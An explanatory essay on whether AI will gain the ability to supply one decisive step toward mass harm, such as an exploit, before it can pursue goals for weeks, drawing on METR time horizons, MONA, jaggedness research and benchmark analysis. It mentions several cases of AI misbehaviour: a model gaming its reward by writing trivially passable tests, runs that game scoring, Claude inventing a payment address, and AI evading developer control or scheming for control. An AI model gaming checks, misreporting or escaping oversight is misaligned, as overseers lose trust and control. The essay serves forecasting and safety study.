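# Will AI be able to take one catastrophic step before it can pursue goals for weeks?

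## What counts as one decisive step, and what counts as pursuing a goal for weeks

Researchers who study catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) worry about two abilities in particular. One is supplying a single decisive step towards mass harm, such as a new software exploit or the fix that rescues a failing laboratory protocol. The other is pursuing one goal for weeks without a human steering. AI systems could acquire these abilities in either order because they improve unevenly. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, describes models that solve in one pass problems that would have counted as research contributions a few years ago. The same models fail at jobs lasting hours because they lose track of an earlier decision, declare a half-finished job done or drift away from the goal.

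A criminal group might have picked its target, rented its servers and planned what to do once inside, and lack only a working exploit (code that turns a software flaw into access). An AI system then finds a flaw that nobody had found before and writes the exploit in an afternoon. Or a small team might have a laboratory, the materials and a written protocol that fails at the same stage every time, until an AI system reads the team's notes and identifies the cause. In both cases the AI finishes its part within a day, and people do the sustained work. An AI that pursued such a goal for weeks would do the sustained work too. It would open the accounts, hire the contractors, notice in the second week that a supplier had backed out, find another, and still be working towards the same goal in the fourth.

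Which ability comes first matters to people who hope to get most of AI's benefits from systems that do only short jobs. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman argue that most of AI's power will come from systems with short-term goals, whose products people can judge on their merits. They write that such systems cannot, by design, have the long-term goal of taking over the world. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, presents a training method based on a related hope. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an agent for a whole chain of actions, so an early action can earn credit for setting up a later trick. The researchers had a language model write tests for a program and then write the program. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. When they instead rewarded each action only for its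 immediate result and an overseer's judgement of how useful it looked for the rest of the job, the trick did not appear.

Neither group claims that short jobs are harmless. Barak and Edelman set aside the risk that humans will use AI to build deadlier weapons, and they count hacking among the engineers' skills at which AI may excel. Farquhar and colleagues warn that designers must keep each step safely smaller than one that could do unacceptable damage by itself, and that nobody knows how small that is for strongly superhuman systems. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists a limited planning horizon as a design option but concedes that a naive version would leave agents without the long-range planning that many customers want. The safety of short horizons depends on how much harm an AI can do in one short task. If that includes a decisive step, a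 short horizon may still guard against an AI that schemes for control, but it would not stop the criminal group from getting its missing exploit.

### What makes a step decisive

A decisive step is one bounded piece of work whose success removes the main remaining obstacle to a catastrophe.

Which obstacle is the main remaining one depends on the actor. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, written by Carter Musheno in 2026 for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes this with a gate and a ladder. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and the ladder is the expertise, money, materials, access and staff the actor already has. AI can add rungs. An explanation of uranium enrichment adds a rung for someone with no centrifuges but leaves the gate far out of reach, while a state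 with a civilian nuclear programme may gain a good deal from similar help. Whether a piece of work is decisive therefore depends on the actor, so a forecast has to name the actor and its starting point.

"Bounded" means that the work begins with a problem someone can state and ends with a product someone can use. This is a larger unit than the step in *MONA*, which ends whenever the environment responds, for example after one turn of dialogue. Writing an exploit may involve hundreds of those steps, as the system tries something, reads the error and tries again, but it is still one decisive step if a person hands over the problem and gets back working code. The limit has to be on the AI's running time, and one day is reasonable. Otherwise, a system that worked on an exploit for a month would count as evidence for both abilities. The problem itself can be of any difficulty, so one that would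 occupy a specialist for two months qualifies if the AI solves it in one sitting.

Single-step catastrophic competence is the ability to supply a decisive step reliably enough, given affordable retries, to matter. Retries change the arithmetic a great deal. If a system succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

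$$1-(1-p)^n,$$

so a system that succeeds 2% of the time has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred tries. Real attempts are not independent, though. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do on their own, gives an example in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. Retries plainly help with the mixed third. For the tasks it always failed it is hard to say, since METR now makes six runs per task and a problem that resists six attempts might yield to the fiftieth. The user must also be able to tell which attempt worked. That is easy with an exploit, which either gives access or doesn't. A protocol fix takes bench time to check, so each retry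 costs far more.

### How much harm counts as a catastrophe

California's legislature put numbers on the word in SB 53, a law on large AI developers enacted in September 2025. In the text that an online archive of AI policy documents reproduces as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in one of three kinds of conduct:

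- giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The list treats the two opening examples differently. Expert help to a weapon-maker falls under the weapons clause even if a human directs every move. The cyber clause covers only conduct without meaningful human oversight, so on a plain reading it does not cover a model that hands a finished exploit to a human attacker. Legislators also excluded information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form, so the question is what the model adds.

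Developers set different thresholds. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, "severe harm" means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economy loses hundreds of billions of dollars, at least a hundred times California's monetary threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives no general number. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, which covers such things as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, although a footnote on novel biological and chemical weapons takes the consequences of COVID-19 as the yardstick.

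California's casualty and damage figures are the most workable definition of a catastrophe for forecasting which ability comes first. They are public, numerical and low enough that one incident could plausibly cross them. The definition works better without California's list of conduct, which would exclude the exploit example for reasons unrelated to what the AI can do. OpenAI's threshold is a stricter alternative, and using it will change some answers. A decisive step towards a billion dollars of damage may be much easier to find than one towards thousands of deaths.

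Anthropic's policy also contains the closest thing to a published test for a decisive step in biology. An AI system meets the policy's threshold for novel weapons if it can replace the scarce expertise that is currently the main barrier. It must let a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes do what would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The baseline for comparison is a world with only the AI models of 2023. However, the threshold covers the whole path from design to deployment, which is more than one step.

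### Three different things called a horizon

The word "horizon" causes much of the confusion in this debate because it can mean how much working time a task takes a human (task length), how long the AI system keeps going (running time), or how far ahead its goal lies (reach).

How long a task takes a human, how long an AI runs, and how far ahead its goal or advice reaches can differ widely. METR's original paper on task length, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), includes a task in which the solver must speed up a program that replays past financial trades, aiming for a thirtyfold gain by rewriting parts of it to run on a graphics chip. This takes a skilled human about eight hours, so an AI that succeeds gets credit for a task length of eight hours. The AI may run for only an hour or two, since METR finds that agents are typically several times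 faster than humans on the tasks they complete. Its goal doesn't extend beyond the task, because it ends when the program passes its checks. A script that restarts a web server whenever it crashes may run for years, although each restart would take a human only a minute. A chatbot that recommends a pension plan in ten seconds gives advice that reaches thirty years ahead.

Training like that in *MONA* limits how far ahead an agent learns to optimise. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that an agent trained on immediate rewards can still behave sensibly over long periods, much as a language model trained to predict the next word can write a coherent paragraph.

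Chen and colleagues measure a task's horizon by the number of decisions it requires in sequence. They separate this from context length, which is how much text a model can attend to at once, and from memory, which is whether information survives from one session to the next. An agent with a short context can finish a long task if its scaffold, the software that supplies tools, memory and repeated calls to the model, keeps good summaries. A model with a very long context may still start each session with no memory of earlier ones. Chen and colleagues report that the length of task a system can finish is often limited more by the scaffold than by the model. The ability to pursue a goal for weeks therefore depends on the model and scaffold together, and could arrive through better scaffolds alone.

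Long-horizon agency means pursuing one aim over weeks of real time, replanning after setbacks, without human steering. It requires both a long running time and the ability to do long tasks. A server script that runs for weeks doesn't qualify, because it never replans. A large set of small jobs doesn't qualify either. METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, since many solvers could split them up. Its model of a long task is something like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that only someone who remembers what has already been tried would understand.

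We count weeks of real time because an AI might do a month of human work in a few hours. That would be strong evidence of depth, meaning that it can solve very hard bounded problems, but weak evidence of persistence, which is how long it can keep useful work directed at one aim. A fast enough system might never need persistence for work that stays inside a computer. It is much more likely to need it for work that must wait on deliveries, experiments or other people's replies.

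### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon, the most quoted number in this area, measures only the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time the task takes skilled humans.

METR starts with a collection of tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks, ranging from picking out the one shell script among four file names (three seconds) to projects that take many hours. The current suite has 228.

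To measure how long its tasks take humans, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt them against the clock. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary mean does. The professionals know the field but have never seen the particular project. That matters a lot, because when Kwa and colleagues compared groups on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. Where a task has no usable human timing, METR relies on an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) put the share of such tasks at 29% in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Human timings are scarcest for long tasks. When METR released the present suite, it had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

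Then the AI system, a model inside a scaffold, attempts every task several times (about eight in the original study, six now). Each run counts as a success or a failure, and reviewers look for runs in which the system gamed the scoring. The time horizon does not depend on how long the AI took.

Finally METR fits a curve to the results. It is a logistic curve, an S-shape that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

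$$p = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the predicted chance of success, $t$ is the time the task takes a human, and METR estimates $h$ and $\beta$ for each AI system. When $t$ equals $h$, $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The steepness $\beta$ determines how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Solving the formula for $t$ gives the time horizon for any other success rate. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) writes this as $h(1/p-1)^{1/\beta}$, which for 80% is $h(1/4)^{1/\beta}$.

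A hypothetical system with $h$ of two hours and $\beta$ of 0.86 has an 80% time horizon of 24 minutes. That is a fifth of $h$, in line with the four- to sixfold gap that Kwa and colleagues found. The curve gives the system a 23% chance of success on an eight-hour task and about 5% on a 60-hour task. The 50% time horizon may therefore understate what a patient attacker could get out of a system if they need only one success and can tolerate many failures.

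The curve is also least reliable at the far end. It is fitted with only two numbers, so its estimates at 20% and 80% are not truly independent of the one at 50%, as one of the method's main designers explained in a January note for METR (2026). Nguyen and Fithian refitted the data with a more flexible curve and found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI systems. Moving from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

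METR says its time horizons measure how hard a task is, not how long an AI can act autonomously. Its January note describes a time horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate, and calls it "fraught" to speculate about time horizons of months or years. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most human projects of that length involve other people, and no task in the suite would show whether an AI with a three-year time horizon needs a manager. The suite also cannot measure time horizons that long. Since May 2026 METR has marked every estimate above 16 hours as unreliable, and a working month is 167 hours.

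### A rule for scoring the forecast

If nobody defines the terms, almost no evidence can disprove a claim that one ability will arrive "well before" the other. The following rule would make it possible to show that a forecast was wrong.

*The decisive-step test.* An evaluator independent of the developer names an actor, lists what that actor already has, and chooses ten problems, each of which would be the main remaining obstacle to the actor causing harm above California's figures. The AI works on safe stand-ins for these problems, such as a replica network or a harmless procedure of similar difficulty. It gets a statement of the problem and at most one day per attempt. It passes if $100,000 worth of attempts per problem produces a success the actor could recognise on at least five of the ten, and the same actor with 2023 tools would have managed none.

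In the four-week test, the evaluator sets ten projects. Each has a single aim that takes at least 28 days of real time to reach and can't be split into independent pieces. In every project, events wreck the AI's current plan at least twice. Humans may grant permissions and answer the AI's messages as a supplier or customer would, but they may not advise it on what to do next. The AI passes if it reaches the aim in at least five projects, again with a budget of $100,000 each. The budgets are equal so that a forecaster can't implicitly allow more retries for one ability than for the other.

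An ability arrives on the date when a developer first announces a system that passes, even if the evaluator reports later. METR also dates its measurements by announcement. Dating this way prevents a slow evaluation from changing which ability counts as first. Companies may have stronger systems that they haven't announced, so both dates will tend to be later than when the abilities first existed.

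"Well before" should mean a gap of at least twelve months. The typical error on a time horizon is about a factor of two in each direction, according to METR's January note. On the current suite, the time horizon of the best systems since 2023 has doubled about every 131 days, so an error of that size moves a date by roughly four months either way. Two abilities that arrived together could therefore look eight months apart. Twelve months is only a little longer than that, and tests as new as these would probably be noisier than METR's. If one ability arrives and the other doesn't follow within a year, the forecast resolves at the end of that year. If the gap is smaller, the abilities count as arriving together.

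Which comes first still depends heavily on the thresholds. If the test for pursuing a goal for weeks is success in all ten four-week projects, the decisive step will almost automatically come first. If a step counts as decisive only after a real catastrophe has followed, pursuing a goal for weeks will tend to come first. Forecasters should therefore set the numbers before they see results. They should also keep separate dates for hacking and for biology, since a test on a replica network can show within minutes whether an exploit works, while checking a protocol fix means waiting for the experiment.

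## The view that one decisive step comes first

Some researchers expect AI to become dangerous at one narrow task before it can run a long project. The argument is based on the observation that AI abilities grow unevenly. The way developers train models gives a reason to expect the fastest growth on bounded problems where success can be tested quickly. Someone who needs only one success can also keep trying, whereas a project of a hundred steps fails unless nearly all of them go right. Hardly anyone makes the whole argument in one place, so the strongest version combines parts defended by different people.

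### An uneven frontier

The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 field experiment on knowledge workers by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues. The frontier is the boundary between tasks that AI can and can't do. In the experiment, this boundary did not match people's sense of which tasks were hard. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea back to Hans Moravec, who noticed in 1988 that high-level reasoning was easier for computers than perception.

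Helen Toner of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues in her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* that the gaps in AI's abilities might not fill in as models improve, though many people expect them to. She says that "maybe AI will keep sucking in important ways." She cites models that answered about half the questions on a PhD-level science test but struggled to see whether two lines crossed once or twice. She also describes a small shop that Anthropic let its model Claude run for its staff. Claude made sales, but it sold metal cubes at a loss and sometimes gave customers a payment address it had made up. Toner does not predict that a catastrophic ability will arrive first. She asks for more curiosity about "the order in which we get different capabilities" and about the time between them.

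Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, comes closer to naming a specific ability. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, an interview from July 2025, he calls AI "spiky" and says its progress "occurs quickly in some particulars and more slowly in others." The spike that worries him is the automation of software attack and defence, where the first mover gains a large but short-lived advantage. Danzig thinks officials who wait for general AI before acting are repeating the mistake of some Joint Staff members in the 1990s, who opposed vaccinating troops against anthrax because they preferred to wait for one vaccine against every biological threat.

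Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) state this view most directly in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by the research organisation RAND: "Dangerous capabilities may precede AGI under any definition." They define AGI, artificial general intelligence, as a system that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They are referring to systems that fall short of this but are still dangerous in cybersecurity, biology or persuasion, and they add that narrow economic ability may come before general autonomy. They present this as a possibility that planners should cover and do not estimate its probability.

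A spike in ability can also appear with little warning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of adding large numbers, which models did much better once people prompted them to work step by step. A new way of using a system could likewise make it capable of a decisive step after developers have tested and released it.

It is unclear whether this unevenness will last, but Morris and colleagues propose a way to track it. They score a model on each task by how many standard deviations it is above or below the human average, with a cap on extreme scores. The "jaggedness index" is the standard deviation of those scores, so a model that is equally far ahead of people at everything has an index of zero. In their worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 above the human average in competition mathematics and 1.02 below it in visual puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50.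 Gemini 3 Pro was 2.29 and 0.47 above average on the same tasks, and the index fell to 0.91. Two tasks can't establish a trend, but if models improve faster at their weak tasks than at their strong ones, the ability to take a decisive step would lose its lead over the ability to pursue goals for weeks.

### Why quick feedback favours bounded problems

AI abilities develop unevenly, and the best reason to expect faster improvement on bounded technical problems is reinforcement learning, the training method behind much recent progress. A model attempts a task many times, something scores each attempt, and training makes the model behave more as it did in the attempts that scored well. The method needs a score that arrives quickly and is hard to fake. Exploits provide such a score, as do mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step.

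Toner gives this as the first explanation of why AI might stay jagged, and contrasts mathematics and code with business strategy, where nobody learns for years whether a decision was good. Toner also gives the example of planning a summer of camps for several children, which isn't intellectually demanding but is hard to score.

A training environment that runs day and night for 30 days can score 4,320 ten-minute attempts, but only one attempt at a project that takes a month. If that project fails, the model also learns less from the score, because any of several thousand actions could have caused the failure. Developers can run many copies at once, but each copy of a month-long project needs its own realistic suppliers, customers and setbacks, and nobody can reset a negotiation the way a program resets a test server in seconds.

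Most of Toner's other explanations lead to the same conclusion. A model can read a whole codebase as text, but managing research grants at a university requires knowing which guidance is out of date and whom to call about an exception. An agent that spends weeks on the open web also meets many people who may try to trick it, unlike an agent that works on a copy of a program on a private machine.

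A quick test of success lets developers train the ability and lets users recognise the one good answer among many bad ones, which is why exploits are such a strong case for this view. But a task's length does not determine how easy it is to check. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, mentions an AI-driven conversion of Bun, a codebase of 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. That work has a built-in check, because the new version should behave like the old one. Fixing a failing laboratory protocol is a bounded task, but the fix is slow to check. The training argument therefore strongly supports an early decisive step in hacking and gives much weaker support to one in biology.

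### Many tries at one step, one try at many steps

If a system solves a particular problem on 2% of its attempts, going from 100 independent tries to 200 raises the chance of at least one success from 87% to

$$1-(1-0.02)^{200} \approx 0.98.$$

The $100,000 budget in the decisive-step test would pay for 200 attempts at $500 each. *On Jaggedness* (Coey, 2026) states the general principle that a system's best performance matters more when one success is enough, as in scientific work where results are easy to check.

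The calculation assumes that failed attempts take little time and effort and that success is easy to recognize. If each attempt takes two weeks in a laboratory, 200 of them in a row take nearly eight years. It also assumes that each attempt at the particular problem has a 2% chance of success. If a system instead always solves 2% of problems and never solves the others, 200 attempts at one problem still have only a 2% chance of success. Real systems fall somewhere between these two cases. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures, when independent runs would have given about 60%. An attacker who would settle for a flaw in any of 200 programs can largely avoid this problem, because trying each program once gives close to 200 independent attempts.

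For a long project the same arithmetic runs in the other direction. If a project has 100 steps, each succeeds 95% of the time, and one failure ruins everything, then the whole project succeeds with probability

$$0.95^{100} \approx 0.006,$$

or 0.6%. Even odds would require 99.3% reliability at each step. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of 10,664 agent runs, success did fall roughly geometrically as tasks got longer. How steeply it fell depended on the kind of task almost as much as on the model. The worst was a family called "cipher", in which one wrong edit near the start spoils everything after it.

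The argument's weak point is its assumption that one failure ruins the whole task. If an agent that gets 95% of steps right also notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective reliability rises to 99.5% per step, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 0.6% to 61%. So the ability to pursue goals for weeks may seem out of reach for a long time and then arrive quickly, after a seemingly modest improvement in catching errors.

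The main advantage of a single step is that its failures can stay private and have few consequences. A failed exploit on a private replica leaves no trace, for example, but a failed attempt to hire a contractor may end a long project. In theory, retries help long projects too. A project with a 0.6% chance of success, tried 200 times independently, succeeds at least once about 70% of the time. But 200 month-long attempts in a row take more than 16 years, and 200 copies running side by side write to the same suppliers and set off the same alarms.

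Uneven ability also reduces an AI's chance of completing a long project more than its chance of completing a single step. Suppose a project requires 100 steps, and the AI has a 99.9% chance of success on 99 of them and a 5% chance on the other. Its average success rate per step is 99%, but it completes the project less than 5% of the time. If a person does the weak step and always gets it right, the project succeeds 91% of the time. Coey makes this point about economic value, arguing that an uneven system is already very useful where people can choose to give it only the tasks it is good at. The same holds for a criminal group that does its own planning and asks AI only for the exploit.

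### Does an agent have a half-life?

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, turned the compounding of errors into a formula. Ord, who works on AI governance at Oxford, supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with the minutes counted in human working time. Success then declines the way a radioactive substance decays:

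$$S = 2^{-t/h}$$

Here $S$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the length of the task and $h$ is the half-life, or 50% time horizon. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work and about a 3% chance of finishing a five-day week's. That would explain why an AI that can do a day's work can't necessarily do a week's.

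The model also gives a rough estimate of how much sooner retries put a task within reach. Its 2% horizon is 5.6 times its 50% horizon, or two and a half doublings. At the current doubling time of about 131 days, a user who can work with a 2% success rate would be able to tackle a given task about eleven months before a user who needs a 50% success rate. That is just short of the twelve months that would count as "well before".

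Under the half-life model, the 50% horizon determines the horizons at all other success rates, and the 80% horizon should be about a third as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original data, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes and the 80% horizon was 15 minutes, about a quarter as long. Ord judged this close enough to the prediction given the noise.

An illustrative system has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours. The half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 5.2 hours, which is too long. The other two curves in the table, METR's logistic curve and a Weibull curve, each have a second adjustable number, so they can pass through both points. The Weibull curve is a standard extension of the half-life model in which the failure rate may rise or fall over time.

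| Task length (human working time) | Constant half-life | Weibull curve | METR's logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 88% | 80% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 83 hours (half a working month) | 3% | 12% | 20% |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 0.07% | 3% | 13% |

Everything below the 16-hour row is extrapolation, and horizon estimates are uncertain even in the middle of the range. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The table's figures illustrate how much the choice of curve matters and are not forecasts.

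The curves differ because a system that fails fairly often on three-hour tasks but still completes half of the 16-hour ones has a success rate that declines slowly with task length. The other two models can fit this slow decline, unlike the half-life model, and they extend it to longer tasks. Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found that the failure rate of leading models fell as tasks went on. Ord then dropped the assumption of a constant half-life in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026.

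If agents do become less likely to fail the longer they keep going, long projects would be less fragile than the compounding arithmetic suggests, which would weaken the view that one decisive step comes first. But the slow decline in success rates has another possible explanation, which Ord mentioned in a 2025 footnote. If every task has a constant half-life, but it is 5 hours for half of the tasks and 90 hours for the rest, the overall success rate is 50% at 16 hours and 26% at 83 hours, the latter even higher than the logistic curve gives. The decline is slow because the agent has failed nearly all the hard tasks by 83 hours and its successes come almost entirely from the easy ones, even though its chance of failing per hour stays constant within each task.

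Zhao proved that a success curve alone can't show which explanation is right. A logistic curve as flat as the one in the table is compatible with failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise within each task. Repeated runs give more information. If every task has a constant failure rate, an agent should succeed twice in a row at a task of a given length as often as it succeeds once at tasks twice that long, whatever the mix of easy and hard tasks. The single task with the same chance of success is more than twice as long if the failure rate falls during a task, and less than twice as long if it rises.

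For the typical leading model in METR's original data, succeeding twice in a row was about as likely as succeeding once on a task roughly 1.3 times as long. All five leading models were clearly below two, the factor a constant failure rate would give, even when Zhao compared only runs from separate batches. The newer data are less clear. Most leading models were again below two overall, but none was clearly below it when Zhao used only the tasks that METR had timed with real people. Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling failure rate for any model.

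These results rest on assumptions that the data can't verify, and they have two possible explanations. Errors may compound within a task, or long tasks may be harder for AI than their length in human hours suggests. Either way, the 20% in the table is weak support for expecting AI to keep going for weeks. It probably means that AI can do some 83-hour tasks nearly every time and others almost never. A user who can choose among many long projects could find some that AI can complete, but a user with one particular project may fail however many times they try.

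### The proofs of 2026

Mathematics gives the clearest evidence that AI's depth can advance far ahead of its ability to pursue goals over long periods. Genewein and colleagues list several results from 2026. OpenAI's systems showed that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time under an outside force. An AI system also proposed a proof, written in Lean, of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups. A single batch of AI runs produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many also in Lean. These problems had resisted specialists for years, and each has the features identified in the training argument: a complete statement, no need for contact with the outside world, and a result that others can check.

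One objection is that none of these results came from one quick step. Genewein and colleagues write that the systems achieve them only with a lot of money and computing power. A proof found through a long search may be evidence of persistence as much as depth.

The strength of the objection depends on the kind of search. A wide search launches thousands of separate attempts and discards the failures. No attempt needs to remember anything from the others, so the retry arithmetic applies, with a large number of attempts. A deep search takes persistence, because it builds one lemma on another for days and has to keep track of what it has established and ruled out. Under the one-day limit on a decisive step, a proof that took a week would count as evidence for both abilities.

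Cost is a weaker objection because it is falling. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload falls fourfold each year. At that rate, a search that costs $1 million today would cost about $100,000 in 20 months.

Deep searches in mathematics also undermine part of the case for the single step. If a program can check each lemma, the system can retry a faulty one before it builds anything on top. If each try succeeds 95% of the time, a chain of 100 steps succeeds 99% of the time with up to three tries per step, compared with 0.6% with only one. So length is not much of an obstacle when each step can be tested. Projects in which a mistake shows up only weeks later should stay out of reach longest, and these include most projects that depend on other people.

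Morris and colleagues raise a different objection. They write that complex catastrophic actions "rarely rely on a single narrow skill", because they combine reasoning, coding and knowledge of the field. They expect a rise in a model's general ability to be the greater warning sign. They also say that a system with very uneven abilities may still depend on people to fill its gaps, which arguably lowers the risk that it escapes human control. This is reassuring about AI acting alone, but not about a capable group that lacks one skill, because the group already has the other skills and would willingly fill the system's gaps. The disagreement is largely about how many such groups exist and how often they lack only one skill.

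## The view that depth and persistence advance together

Morris and colleagues expect a rise in general ability to be a better warning of catastrophe than a spike in one skill. Some people who follow AI progress go further and doubt that depth and persistence can arrive far apart. They accept that AI's abilities are uneven, but argue that these two draw on much the same competence, so a system that could supply a decisive step would already be close to pursuing a goal for weeks. They can point to how long hard problems take, how benchmark scores rise together, and the similar pace at which time horizons have grown in different fields.

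### Hard steps take a long time

Finding a new flaw in well-defended software can take a specialist days or weeks, even if the resulting exploit looks like a single step from outside. Most guesses about where the program might break are wrong, and the specialist has to remember which ones. A promising crash may lead nowhere and force a new plan. The search therefore requires planning, keeping track and recovering from mistakes, which are most of what a month-long project demands. If AI systems find exploits in the same way, they can't gain depth without also gaining much of the persistence that long projects need.

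METR's measurements don't separate depth from persistence either. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that a month-long task on METR's scale might be closer to a difficult theorem than to a month of routine programming. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) suggests something similar about competitive programming, where the hard questions seem to be harder in ways other than taking longer. A rising time horizon could therefore reflect more depth, more persistence or both.

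But AI systems may not work the way the specialist does. METR explains that agents finish tasks faster than people largely because they take fewer actions, since they often write code in one go where a human would iterate, and they have less to look up. If the specialist spends much of the three weeks learning an unfamiliar program, a model that reads the whole program in minutes skips that work and has less to remember. Completing a hard step is good evidence of persistence only when the AI's own search is long and each stage builds on the last. Even then, a day of searching doesn't involve waiting for a supplier or noticing that one has backed out.

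### One factor behind many benchmark scores

The statistical argument starts from the fact that an AI model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the rest, even though the benchmarks are supposed to measure different things. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The figure was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

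The Epoch Capabilities Index compresses this pattern into one number per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which resembles the one examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. The predicted score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)\big)$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. The function $\sigma$ is an S-curve that keeps the score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The public version of the index rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet sits at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

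Ho and colleagues then checked whether this capability score predicts METR's time horizons. They fitted a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models in METR's data and keeping the rest for validation. The line accounted for 85% of the variation. The median was 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data for the same test. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software fixes similar in subject to METR's tasks, predicted worse than guessing the average. Many of the 38 benchmarks are question sets that a model answers in one go, so it is fairly striking that together they predict the length of software task a model can finish. They also found that the best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year. Their line converts that gain into a time horizon that doubles roughly every four months, close to what METR measures directly.

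An independent analyst used the same approach in February 2026 to forecast time horizons that METR had not yet published. The analyst added four newer benchmarks to the index, fitted a line to eight recent models, and got a close match for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. For the untested models, the forecast put Claude Opus 4.6 far ahead of GPT-5.3-Codex. Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with many benchmark scores, which changed the estimated difficulty of two of the added benchmarks, and the refitted forecast put GPT-5.3-Codex slightly ahead. The general factor seems to place a model within a broad range, but not precisely enough to show which of two similar models can do longer tasks.

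Release date could explain much of the correlation between models' abilities. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies correlate strongly because both grow with age. Similarly, models from 2025 beat models from 2023 at nearly everything, and that alone would produce a large common factor, even if developers had to work on each ability separately.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds in which AI abilities could rise together. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together only because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

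In Epoch AI's analysis, the first component, the general factor, explained about half of the variation in scores, and the second was borderline significant. Models high on the second component were good at simulated office work, operating a computer and building factories in the game Factorio, but worse than expected at video, a visual physics test and the hardest tier of a research mathematics benchmark. The five models highest on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and GPT-5 was among the five lowest. Apart from the vision tests, this is close to a division between persistence and depth. It is thin evidence for the contingent world, since the division appeared among models on sale at the same time.

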